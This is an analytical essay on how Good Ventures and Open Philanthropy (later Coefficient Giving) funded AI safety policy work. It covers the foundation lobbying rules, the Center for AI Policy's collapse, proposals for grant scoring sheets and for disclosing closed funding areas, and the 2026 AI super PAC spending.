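Good Ventures is a private foundation, and federal law treats private foundations more strictly than ordinary charities. Under section 4945 of the tax code, a private foundation that pays for lobbying owes a tax of 20 per cent of what it spent, and a further 100 per cent if it doesn't correct the mistake. In practice it can't make a grant for lobbying. It can still pay for:

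- research that takes a position on a policy, if it sets out the facts fully and fairly
- efforts to persuade regulators or companies
- the general budget of a charity that does some lobbying, as long as the foundation doesn't earmark the money for that
- the part of a project that isn't lobbying

For example, if a think tank's $500,000 AI project includes $100,000 for lobbying, a foundation can give up to $400,000. A foundation can also give to a 501(c)(4) for charitable work, but must check how the group spends the money. The Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on these rules, says that foundations have usually preferred public charities to avoid these checks.

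So Good Ventures could legally have funded a good deal of advocacy, including through general support to a campaigning charity such as PauseAI US. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* lists advocacy among the purposes of the exit grant.

Open Philanthropy had its own 501(c)(4) for lobbying, the Action Fund, which dates from 2016. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* reports that the fund took in $83.2 million and spent $58.6 million in 2024, and lists Tuna as president and Moskovitz and Berger among the directors. Open Philanthropy said it had organised itself as a company rather than a private foundation partly so that its staff could investigate and recommend grants to groups that weren't charities.

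It had used this freedom in other causes. In criminal justice, Open Philanthropy recommended $2 million for a group's "legislative and ballot advocacy, and lobbying efforts". The Action Fund hired its own lobbyists in 2021 to press for spending on pandemic prevention, according to InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund (OPAF)*, a profile by a group critical of left-leaning donors. Legis1 found two reports from the fund for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 for the same Washington lobbying firm. Neither report lists a subject, so it is unclear whether the money was for AI.

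AI received a modest share of the Action Fund's grants. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a database entry based on tax filings, lists $16.8 million of grants that appear to come from the 2024 filing. Americans for Responsible Innovation received $2.9 million, the second-largest amount after $6.4 million for a criminal justice group. The other AI grants on the list were $400,000 or less, and several were for research or training. The previous year's largest AI policy grants were $400,000 to the Federation of American Scientists and $341,660 to IFP Action, compared with $7.7 million for malnutrition advocacy. The 2024 list covers less than a third of what the fund spent that year, so it may omit other AI grants.

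The law therefore affected which account could pay for AI lobbying and made it somewhat more expensive for the donors, but didn't prevent it. Moskovitz and Tuna had the money, a suitable organisation and years of experience with lobbying in other fields. They chose to spend so little of it on AI lobbying, whether because of Muehlhauser's uncertainty, Moskovitz's worries about reputation or a lack of good applicants.

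The finances of advocacy charities also suggest that the law wasn't the main obstacle. According to the 2026 essay, 501(c)(4) groups were short of money largely because foundations and donor-advised funds could seldom support them. A commenter replied that PauseAI US, Lightcone and Palisade, a charity that warns the public and policymakers about AI risk, could all accept money from those sources but were short of money too.

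## What a dominant funder should tell applicants

In June 2025 Green-Lowe's own group, the Center for AI Policy, stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff because it had run out of money. He had asked nearly every large donor in the field for help, and said he still didn't understand why they had refused. The donors may have been right, but the case raises the question of what a funder as large as Open Philanthropy owes the people it turns down and those still deciding whether to apply.

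### Two years in Congress

The center, a 501(c)(4), launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It focused on Congress because Green-Lowe thought only federal law could both overrule very rich companies and outlast a change of president. In April 2024 it published a model bill that would have required safety audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a release if it found the audit inadequate. A 2025 version relied more on private auditors, to appeal to Republicans.

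By May 2025 the center had held 406 meetings with congressional staff and 20 events. Green-Lowe said that three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, but that he couldn't name them because of Washington etiquette. None of those bills passed, though Congress passed very little in that period. The center also endorsed about a dozen other bills. It was the only listed supporter of one that would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers, to stop terrorists from ordering an AI-designed weapon by mail.

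Green-Lowe estimated that the AI safety movement had spent about $2 million on the center. That is nearly $5,000 per meeting, ignoring the center's other work.

In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding each new employee but only about one hour raising the money for that person's annual salary. He reached a full team of ten in January 2025, and then funding fell by more than half. By May the center had about $150,000 left and was spending at least $133,000 a month.

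A public appeal brought in some gifts, including one of $10,000, but not enough. The Center for AI Policy kept a small reserve for reviewing bills and supporting its grassroots network. It estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

### What the donors told him

Open Philanthropy gave Green-Lowe the fullest answer. In an email, staff praised the center's thinking on policy and said the center's lobbying record was better than they had first thought. But they still doubted its "political aptitudes". They thought its real strengths were developing policies and educating officials, which an ordinary charity could do. They also applied an "especially high bar" to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups, because such grants were more sensitive and less favourably taxed, which made donors scarce. They added that several other advocacy groups were doing great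 work and there wasn't enough money for them all.

The other donors explained less:

- Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, said the center was doing good work but that its donors had more promising options in AI policy than they could fund.
- The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection in March 2024. One of its managers later told Green-Lowe he worried that the center was blurring extinction with everyday AI failures to gain influence.
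- Some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders thought other groups had changed policy more, but didn't say which policies.
- Macroscopic Ventures, another AI safety funder, gave no reason.

Other applicants had similar trouble. Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution with more than 15 years' experience as an advocate, wanted to start an AI safety communications project. According to Green-Lowe, Open Philanthropy talked with him for several weeks and then turned him down without a detailed explanation.

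### Four explanations for the refusals

Some of the donors may have refused because they disliked lobbying in general. One Long-Term Future Fund manager, who had worked at the center, told Green-Lowe he found political advocacy unpromising. But such a dislike can't explain why Open Philanthropy refused, because it had recommended a grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation the previous August. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also supported advocacy groups, including the center.

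The funders may have doubted this center in particular. A former employee who wrote about its closure first assumed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but changed their mind after talking to people who knew the funders. Several of these people blamed the center's own mistakes, mainly hiring too quickly, but also putting people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacking technical expertise. Two founding members had also left early. One was co-founder Thomas Larsen, who, according to Green-Lowe, had found political change harder than he expected. Green-Lowe accepted that Larsen's departure counted against the center but thought donors had given it far too much weight.

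A third possibility is that donors feared being publicly associated with the center. It talked openly about AI killing everyone, and one supporter guessed that this made funders nervous. Open Philanthropy's remark about sensitivity gives the guess some support. But a sceptical commenter pointed out that a donor who admired the group but couldn't fund it openly would probably have recommended it to bolder donors or publicly praised its work. An Open Philanthropy employee had done that for Lightcone. Nobody seems to have done it for the center, though Longview praised the group privately and said it might recommend the group in future.

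Finally, the donors may have thought, as most of them said, that other groups would do more with the money. One major donor told Green-Lowe it judged groups by how much good their bills would do and how close those bills had come to passing. He couldn't see why this counted against the center, since its bills were less likely to pass but would achieve much more.

A hypothetical example shows why the two sides could disagree. If a modest bill is worth 5 points and a group adds 5 percentage points to its chance of passing, the group's work is worth 0.25 points. If an ambitious bill is worth 100 points, another group's work on it is worth 0.1 points if it adds 0.1 percentage points to the bill's chance, but 0.5 points, twice as much as the first group's, if it adds 0.5 percentage points. Nobody could tell which of those two estimates was right by watching the group's lobbyist for two years.

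The number of refusals is weaker evidence against the center than it looks. Green-Lowe listed eight donors who had turned him down in 2025. If each donor independently had a 30 per cent chance of rejecting a good group, the chance that all eight would reject it is less than one in 10,000. If they all relied on the same few people in Washington, that chance could be as high as 30 per cent. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me", and some donors cited the opinions of third parties.

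The evidence is good enough to rule out that Open Philanthropy had a blanket ban on funding lobbying. It most likely refused the center a grant because it had real doubts about the center and held it to a higher standard as a lobbying group. We can't tell whether a charity with the same record would have got the grant, because Open Philanthropy never said how much higher the standard was. It also didn't say in its email whether Good Ventures would have funded a lobbying group at all.

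### Who judged the applications

Green-Lowe suspected that grantmakers preferred research because most of them had been researchers. He looked at the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of staff who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He counted someone as a full political expert only if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job persuading people to adopt a position. He counted borderline cases as half an expert and people with about a year's experience as 15 per cent.

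He counted one clear expert, five borderline cases and ten people with slight experience as 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 political experts. For researchers, he counted 15 people fully, and the five borderline cases and three of the people with slight experience as half each. That makes 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19 researchers, or 3.8 for every political expert. He didn't think it was a coincidence that the field these people funded had about three researchers for every advocate.

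The ratio of researchers to political experts depends heavily on how the five borderline cases are classified. It falls to 2.2 to one if all five are counted as political experts and rises to 8.6 to one if all are counted as researchers. Green-Lowe also counted some recent graduates as researchers and left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders. Still, researchers outnumber political experts on any of these counts.

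The census is better evidence that few grantmakers had the experience to tell good lobbying from bad than that they were biased. It doesn't prove bias, because the funders and the groups they supported hired from the same small movement, so both would have had many researchers even if everybody judged applications fairly. Former lobbyists might also be just as fond of lobbying as researchers may be of research. The grantmakers did consult outsiders, but Green-Lowe had heard that many of these advisers were junior, such as first-time congressional fellows. Open Philanthropy hired someone he considered a real governance expert in April 2025, shortly after it turned Green-Lowe down.

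Green-Lowe also found nobody working on AI safety grants who had been a grantmaker at a foundation outside effective altruism. One person had spent a decade as a chief development officer at mainstream organisations, but that job is mostly raising money. Longview employed a man who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a large, long-established foundation, but he didn't work on AI. Green-Lowe thought this explained why funders had never adopted what he considered the ordinary way to award a grant.

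### How a scoring sheet could change a decision

Before he worked on AI, Green-Lowe spent five years running annual grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. Applicants knew the scoring rules in advance. A rehousing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't measure, and the organisers published the results.

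He wanted AI safety funders to do something similar, while leaving them free to overrule a score if they wrote down why. Open Philanthropy did publish six things it considered in AI governance applications:

- the theory of how the project would help
- the applicant's track record
- strategic judgement
- awareness of risks
- cost-effectiveness
- whether the project was a suitable size for the fund

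But it weighed them "holistically", without assigning points. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund gave each application a single overall score from −5 to +5. Green-Lowe sent all five funders a draft of his criticism a week before publishing it. Several corrected factual errors, but he said none of the corrections changed his main point.

Here is an invented example of what he had in mind. A grantmaker has money for one of two groups. She has read the research group's excellent papers and finds the lobbying group a bit disorganised, so she leans towards the researchers. Then she scores both groups out of five:

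| Question | Weight | Research group | Lobbying group |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much would the policy reduce the risk? | 30% | 4 | 4 |
| Can the group reach the people who decide? | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| How good is its past work? | 20% | 5 | 3 |
| How well does it run itself? | 10% | 5 | 2 |
| Weighted score | | 3.1 | 3.6 |

The lobbying group wins because the scoring sheet makes her consider who will read the papers. But if she gives past work 40 per cent and access to decision-makers 20 per cent, the research group wins by 3.9 to 3.4. The result still depends on her judgement, but much of that judgement is now in the weights, where a colleague or an applicant can dispute it.

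Green-Lowe accepted that written criteria can be bad. He criticised one charity's scoring sheet for giving five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that anyone needed the project. He argued that he could see the mistake because the charity had published the sheet.

### Why grantmakers resist scores

Lobbying for a major law is much harder to evaluate than a homeless shelter, which a funder can judge within a year because it fills beds every night. Suppose a good group has a 5 per cent chance of winning such a law in any year and a weak group has a 1 per cent chance. After two years, about 90 per cent of the good groups and 98 per cent of the weak ones will have won no such law. A funder that judged them on laws passed would learn almost nothing about which groups were good.

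Green-Lowe proposed scoring smaller achievements, such as meetings, press coverage and edits to bills. One grantmaker warned him that groups might then hold pointless meetings to raise their scores. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. He compared this to restaurant inspections, where the easiest way to pass is to clean the kitchen. But a meeting with a senator's staff, unlike a clean kitchen, is valuable only if it eventually changes something. The center held hundreds of meetings, and the former employee who described its closure still wrote that "we don't really know" what impact it had.

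Some Open Philanthropy staff had worried about the opposite danger. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, one of them, Claire, wrote that she wanted to avoid "measurability bias", a preference for grants with impressive numbers or credentials. She was writing about a different programme, but the concern applies at least as much to lobbying. The center's former employee thought that funders already gave too much credit for quick, concrete results, and that this put ambitious advocacy at a disadvantage. If so, Green-Lowe's reform could hurt the groups he wanted to help.

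Another possible measure is the "micro-doom", a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A $2 million project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms at $20,000 each. A funder could use this measure to compare grants for lobbying with grants for laboratory research. The Long-Term Future Fund manager who had suggested it to Green-Lowe later decided that such estimates were too hard to do well, and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guesses. Green-Lowe thought a rough estimate was still better than none. He argued that if funders couldn't even guess the order of magnitude, they had no basis for choosing between individual grants and should fund every plausible project in the best category.

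Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the largest funder than for smaller ones. Green-Lowe calculated that about half a per cent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance money would pay at least two people to write and explain criteria full-time. But explaining every refusal might not tell applicants much. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy often declined good projects because it wasn't the right funder or had other priorities that quarter. An applicant who received a numerical score might spend months fixing weaknesses that had nothing to do with the decision.

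Scores therefore seem most useful inside a funder, as a check on its staff's habits. Applicants would gain more from knowing whether the funder will consider their kind of work and what mainly counted against them. Open Philanthropy gave the center more detail on the second point than Green-Lowe acknowledged.

### Saying which areas are closed

The commenter who noticed that Muehlhauser hadn't named Good Ventures among his right-of-center donors also made the best argument for disclosure. The commenter thought it was generally wrong to criticise donors for refusing to support things that conflict with their values, but that when one donor matters so much to a field, others need to know which areas it won't fund. Someone who cares about one of those areas might decide to earn money and fund it instead of working in it. Someone thinking of joining a new group needs to know whether the "800-pound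 gorilla" will ever fund it.

A dominant funder's duty to tell applicants which areas it has closed comes from its size. Suppose a founder will leave her job only if her project has at least a 30 per cent chance of getting funded. She thinks it has a 50 per cent chance if the largest donor is open to it, and 10 per cent if not. If that donor has closed the area without saying so, she will leave her job for a project she would not have started had she known. A donor with 2 per cent of the field's money could close the same area without much affecting her chances.

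Moskovitz had a serious reason for saying less. He found that effective altruists debated every boundary he drew, and he described the attitude in their communities as "give an inch, fight a mile". Habryka's experience suggests that funders who aren't billionaires face this problem too. When he published an unusually thorough account of some grant decisions, a reader predicted that the comments on it would make future grantmakers less willing to explain themselves.

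Political opponents can also quote a published limit. If Good Ventures had announced in 2024 that it wouldn't fund conservative AI advocacy, Republicans who distrusted the AI safety movement could have quoted the announcement for years, even against groups that took no money from Good Ventures. A published list of exclusions can make the excluded work look disreputable to other donors. Muehlhauser said the boundaries were fuzzy and might move, so a precise list could soon have been wrong.

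These are good reasons not to publish a long defence of each exclusion, but weaker reasons for keeping the exclusions themselves quiet. Grantees talk to one another, and when the funder says nothing, they draw up their own lists, as Habryka did. His list was harsher than the policy Muehlhauser described, and Muehlhauser then had to spend time correcting it. A funder could say, "Good Ventures does not currently fund this kind of work, but we will show good proposals to other donors", and decline to discuss its motives. Hostile readers could still quote that, but they would have less material to criticise, and applicants would have most of the information they needed.

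The June 2024 announcement served existing grantees fairly well, since they heard before the public did and got an apology from Berger. It was much less useful to people who hadn't applied yet, because it left out most of the exited areas. One forum user asked how potential donors to work on wild animals or invertebrates were supposed to find out that it needed new donors. The announcement also left out the rule about groups' associations. By the commenter's standard, it was a poor disclosure even though what it said was true.

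Muehlhauser's clarifications that November were better because he encouraged people to apply even if Good Ventures wouldn't fund them. This reduced the need for a precise list, since an applicant could send one proposal and let his staff find a suitable donor. But he left the limits on right-of-center advocacy vague, so a founder couldn't learn whether the field's largest donor might ever support her. Berger's October 2025 update came closer to the standard because it named several of the reopened areas.

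An earlier warning might have helped the Center for AI Policy too. Green-Lowe wrote that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might well have told them he couldn't achieve it on the budget they were offering. But other donors were still giving large sums in 2024, and he built his team relying on their enthusiasm. If Open Philanthropy had mentioned its high bar for lobbying groups, he would have known not to count on its money, but not that the other donors were about to change their minds.

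## Whether the funder's limits narrowed AI governance work

Critics on two sides have accused Open Philanthropy of narrowing AI governance as a whole, though they disagree about what was lost. The closure of the Center for AI Policy doesn't show that the field narrowed, since the group may have been a poor example of its kind and others kept lobbying after it stopped.

### Too much about extinction

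The older complaint is that Open Philanthropy's money pushed AI policy towards extinction risk and away from the harm AI was already doing. Its best-known form is an October 2023 Politico report, which Lazzaro (2023) summarised for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced a plan to license AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries, though many of Politico's sources saw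 a conflict of interest.

The fellows came through Horizon, which started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Politico described the fellows as tied to a network that was "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks". Critics feared that this focus would lead Congress to neglect more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies.

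It is easier to show where the fellows worked than what difference they made. Blumenthal's plan is an awkward example of a distraction, because licensing would itself restrict technology companies. The Senate's inquiry also produced little, and Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it had led to no meaningful AI legislation in 2024. A critic could reply that this was the danger, because a year of talk about extinction had used up the time for simpler laws. Berger put more weight on the arrival of a well-organised lobby against AI safety regulation, which would probably have opposed some of the simpler laws too.

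Policymakers didn't stop paying attention to present harms either. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a chapter on the field's history, Campos and Schiff note that government AI strategy documents very commonly have large sections on ethics. They think that people working on bias, transparency and inequality have been unusually successful, for such a new field, at getting policymakers' attention.

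The older complaint is more plausible about attention than about money. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had directed about $330 million to reducing extreme risks from AI, by Campos and Schiff's count. There is little reason to think that Moskovitz and Tuna would otherwise have spent it on problems such as biased hiring software. But senators have limited time for AI, and when an adviser directs some of it to catastrophic risk, less is left for other AI issues.

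### Too quiet about extinction

Habryka, Green-Lowe, Elmore and Dickens complain that, within work on extinction risk, Open Philanthropy favoured people who were quiet, did research and leaned left. They do not object to the focus on extinction itself.

Open Philanthropy's record in other causes makes this complaint stronger. In the early and mid-2010s, many academics thought that zoning rules made housing more expensive, but almost nobody was organising to change them. Berger, who then handled US policy grants, gave small sums to some of the first campaigners, which was enough to make Open Philanthropy the new movement's biggest funder. He now counts the movement's victories among those Open Philanthropy is proudest of. Green-Lowe makes nearly the same argument about orphaned policies in AI.

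The farm animal programme has gone further and paid for pressure on companies. Berger wrote that corporate campaigns still made up a large part of its work in 2024, when one grantee, the Open Wing Alliance, secured 141 new commitments to stop using eggs from caged hens. So Moskovitz and Tuna's money has supported organisers and confrontation in housing and animal welfare. Campos and Schiff think AI safety could learn from this kind of campaigning. Their example is Henry Spira, who threatened the reputations of firms such as Revlon and McDonald's while talking regularly with their employees.

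Muehlhauser's uncertainty about AI explains some of the difference. Economists had studied zoning for decades before the housing campaigners arrived, and a cage-free egg is easy to define without a research programme.

Politico's list is also slight evidence against the claim that the money leaned left, since two of the four senators named above, Rounds and Young, are Republicans. But Habryka's complaint was mostly about support for conservative organisations, which is different from placing a nonpartisan fellow with a Republican.

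### How the two charges fit together

Both charges can be true, because one is about how much AI policy work deals with extinction and the other is about who gets to do that part of the work.

A funder can shift the field towards extinction risk without favouring groups that avoid public advocacy. This would happen if a foundation added $200 million a year to a field where everyone else spent $100 million, and funded every sort of work on extinction risk, from mathematics to marches. A funder can also decide which of the groups worried about extinction survive while hardly changing the field's overall balance. The same $200 million could have that effect if everyone else spent $2 billion, nearly all of it on privacy, bias and jobs.

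The critics' remedies conflict more than their charges do. Green-Lowe wanted donors to double or triple the budgets of existing AI safety advocates. Anyone who agreed with the critics in Politico would expect that to put even more people in Washington talking about extinction. Sending fewer fellows to the Senate would please those critics, but Green-Lowe would then have fewer offices that understood him.

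Even people who want to slow AI down have disagreed over this. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru founded an institute that aimed to start a "Slow AI" movement, but Campos and Schiff recount that she and other prominent ethics researchers severely criticised the 2023 call for a pause because it emphasised extinction. A grant to a pause campaign would therefore have addressed Elmore's complaint while giving these researchers more to object to.

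Both sides suspect that Open Philanthropy's money protected AI companies. The Effective Altruism Forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA* describes the article as suggesting that Horizon fellows might sympathise with the big companies because of their ties to Open Philanthropy. One commenter connected this with Elmore's claim that funders avoided pause advocacy for fear of losing influence. Campos and Schiff make the similar but more cautious point that close ties to the industry may limit which hostile projects the field's main organisations can fund.

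Donors with no stake in AI companies would therefore help with both complaints, as would funding for policies that both camps like, such as independent audits. Neither would settle how much attention senators should give to the risk of extinction.

### What it would take to narrow a field

A funder's limits narrow a field if three things happen:

1. The funder refuses a kind of work because of what kind it is, and would refuse even a good example.
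2. Other donors don't replace the money.
3. People change what they work on as a result.

A refusal is weak evidence on its own. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy, like most funders, declined the vast majority of the opportunities it came across. If a funder turns down 90 per cent of applicants regardless of the work they do, and five pause groups apply, there is a 59 per cent chance that it will turn down all five. Even with twenty applicants, far more than any cause in this dispute is known to have had, the chance would be 12 per cent.

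Even a deliberate refusal by the largest funder may have little effect on whether work gets done. Jaan Tallinn's money more than replaced what the Foundation for American Innovation had received from Open Philanthropy, and the foundation's work continued. PauseAI US never received money from Open Philanthropy but kept campaigning.

The third condition is the hardest to check, because somebody would have to find the people who gave up and ask them why, and nobody has published such a survey. The conservative organisers of 2026 provide little evidence, since most had never belonged to the circles that sought Open Philanthropy's money. If its limits changed anyone's plans, those people were probably already in AI safety and knew what the funder liked.

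A large funder can also change people's plans without turning down anyone's request for money. The programme that became MATS got its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019 and had five fellows in its first class. It now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, including at some of the biggest companies, according to Berger. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

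A graduate who might have become an organiser may choose research instead because it has a training course, a salary and colleagues, and advocacy doesn't. Nobody has turned her down, so this doesn't meet the first condition, and it would be odd to criticise a funder for paying too well for something useful. But such choices could still produce the imbalance between research and advocacy that Green-Lowe found in his count.

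### How much of the money came from Good Ventures

Habryka and Muehlhauser's disagreement about Good Ventures' share matters for the second condition, since a donor with 95 per cent of the money is harder to replace than one with 60 per cent. After denying the 95 per cent figure, Muehlhauser said he would rather not spend more time on the argument, but he linked to a counterexample, a project several donors had funded together.

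Habryka worked out roughly what the project was worth:

- Donors other than Good Ventures had provided about $20 million a year for four years.
- Open Philanthropy deserved about half the credit for that, so he counted $10 million a year.
- Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.
- The project therefore made up 10 ÷ 610, or about 1.6 per cent, of the money Open Philanthropy influenced.

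With full credit, the figure would be 3.2 per cent. Habryka thought it would take about three such projects a year to pass 5 per cent, and he didn't think they existed.

The numbers closely fit the Lead Exposure Action Fund, so the example was probably not about AI. The fund had raised $104 million to spend on lead poisoning over four years, or $26 million a year. If Good Ventures supplied a fifth of that, as Habryka guessed, the other donors gave about $21 million a year.

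According to an official figure that Berger later gave, donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15 per cent of the money that Open Philanthropy "raised or directed" in 2024. How strongly this counts against Habryka depends on what "raised" means. If the whole lead fund was counted towards 2024, most of the other donors' money was for later years. The table shows how much this could change the percentage, using a total of $650 million for the year and Habryka's guesses about the lead fund.

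| How to count the other donors' money | Amount for 2024 | Good Ventures' share |
|---|---|---|
| In full, when they committed it | $100 million | 85% |
| With the lead fund spread over four years | $38 million | 94% |
| Spread out, with half the credit to Open Philanthropy | $19 million | 97% |

These are rough estimates, and the last two rows are wrong if Open Philanthropy had already spread out the lead fund. But the estimates suggest that the two men may have disagreed mostly about accounting. Good Ventures supplied either 85 per cent of the money or nearly all of it, depending on how one defines influence.

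The share was probably lower for AI alone. Muehlhauser said that in the previous year his organisation had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to work on global catastrophic risks, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had just dropped. He didn't say how much was for AI rather than pandemics, or for advocacy rather than research.

The share of funding that comes from other donors matters less than whether they want to fund the particular work. The work Good Ventures stopped funding made up less than 5 per cent of its giving, or under $30 million on Habryka's figure of $600 million. If other donors supplied only 5 per cent of the combined total, they still had about $32 million, enough to replace everything Good Ventures dropped, but they had their own interests. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors gave more than $300 million over two years on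 Open Philanthropy's advice, mostly for global health.

### Who else paid for advocacy

The Center for AI Policy's accounts allow a rough estimate of the cost of advocacy. The center spent at least $133,000 a month on ten staff, or about $160,000 per person each year. At that rate, the 56 or so advocates in Green-Lowe's count would cost around $9 million a year, and doubling their number would add the same amount. The extra $9 million would be about 1.5 per cent of what Good Ventures gave each year, but nearly half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in its 2024 round.

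The Survival and Flourishing Fund was the closest thing to a replacement, and supported both the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for AI Safety. But it also had to consider Lightcone and other groups that Good Ventures wouldn't fund.

The Future of Life Institute was more willing to pay for public campaigns and supported both PauseAI groups. Longview told Green-Lowe that its donors already couldn't fund all the promising options they had in AI policy. None of the three funders had an AI budget close to Good Ventures', so together they could keep some advocates funded but not double the number.

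Funders may also have relied on the same few people's judgements, as in the Center for AI Policy's case, so several funders could have refused a founder with a bad reputation in Washington on the basis of the same opinions.

### The political money of 2026

Much larger sums arrived in 2026. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios. In July Anthropic gave the group $20 million, on top of the $20 million it gave in February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). That brought the total to at least $100 million, up to two-fifths of it from Anthropic. By the estimate above, $100 million would pay for all of Green-Lowe's advocates for about eleven years.

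Some of the other donors came from the AI safety community. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that six people had given directly to the group's super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose their donors. The six included two Anthropic researchers and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000 to counteract the industry's spending. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

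Public First Action had also given the super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it did not name. Transformer found this ironic in a group that demands transparency from AI companies. The money could not have been Anthropic's, because the company had ruled out using its gift to influence federal elections. That condition has limited effect, because a group that can pay its staff with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

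Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The figure comes from a tracker run by Molly White, who writes Citation Needed. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) put combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto.

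Public First's main opponent was Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, along with the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The group started in August 2025 with around $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the elections.

The largest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York, where one candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, over two-fifths of what the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

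Neither network did better in November. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races also lost. On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Public hostility to AI seems to have been a much stronger force than the networks' spending.

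### Whether this was the money critics wanted

Green-Lowe has the strongest case for calling some of this money a replacement, because he wanted people to promote AI safety laws to Congress and Public First Action can lobby freely. Anthropic's ban on using its gifts for election spending also pushes them towards that work. But the first gift came eight months after the Center for AI Policy had laid off most of its staff. Donors can fund a new group after an old one closes, but the old group's contacts and experience may be gone.

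Money for elections is less useful to a lobbyist than one would expect from the totals. Most of it goes on advertising and stops in November, while a bill needs attention for years. The $15 million that Public First spent on one losing candidate could have paid about 19 lobbyists for five years at the Center for AI Policy's cost per employee. But legislators who have seen $8 million spent against a colleague may want assurance that somebody would defend them, which a policy briefing can't provide.

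It is also much less clear that Public First Action helps conservatives who share the safety movement's concerns. One reader of Transformer's article complained that the group had backed Trump supporters with no real commitment to AI safety over more moderate Republicans, and had annoyed possible allies on the left by joining divisive primaries. Habryka had wanted more AI safety work with the right, which supporting a Republican's campaign doesn't necessarily provide.

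Anthropic's funding is least useful to people who want to confront the company. Public First Action, whose largest known donor is Anthropic, asks for safeguards rather than a halt, while PauseAI wants to stop some of the systems Anthropic is building. The funding may never have led Public First Action to soften its position. But a campaigner who thought Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic made him an unsuitable donor would be unlikely to feel safer relying on Anthropic itself.

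People who share Politico's concerns may see all this as a continuation of the same problem. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors had given to affiliated political groups before the midterms. It listed Anthropic alongside OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz as part of a small group trying to buy influence over its own regulation. On that view, a company that pays to promote stricter rules is still trying to buy the regulation it prefers.

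Future funding could have the same problem. Berger expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That would end the shortage of donors, but many of the new donors would owe their fortunes to the companies that the harshest critics want to stop. Some may sell their shares and feel free to disagree with their old employers.

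### What Coefficient Giving changed

Coefficient Giving has dealt most directly with its dependence on one donor. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors and expanded the team that works with them from two people to ten. Good Ventures also reopened some areas to funding that October, including right-of-center AI policy.

More donors may not make the funder bolder. Berger warned in March 2026 that growth and work with more donors would create a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" towards caution, and he wanted to keep making occasional bets that looked weird. His worry is reasonable, because each additional donor is another person who might object to a grant. Staff can still offer a project that one donor dislikes to another donor separately, but that takes more of their time.

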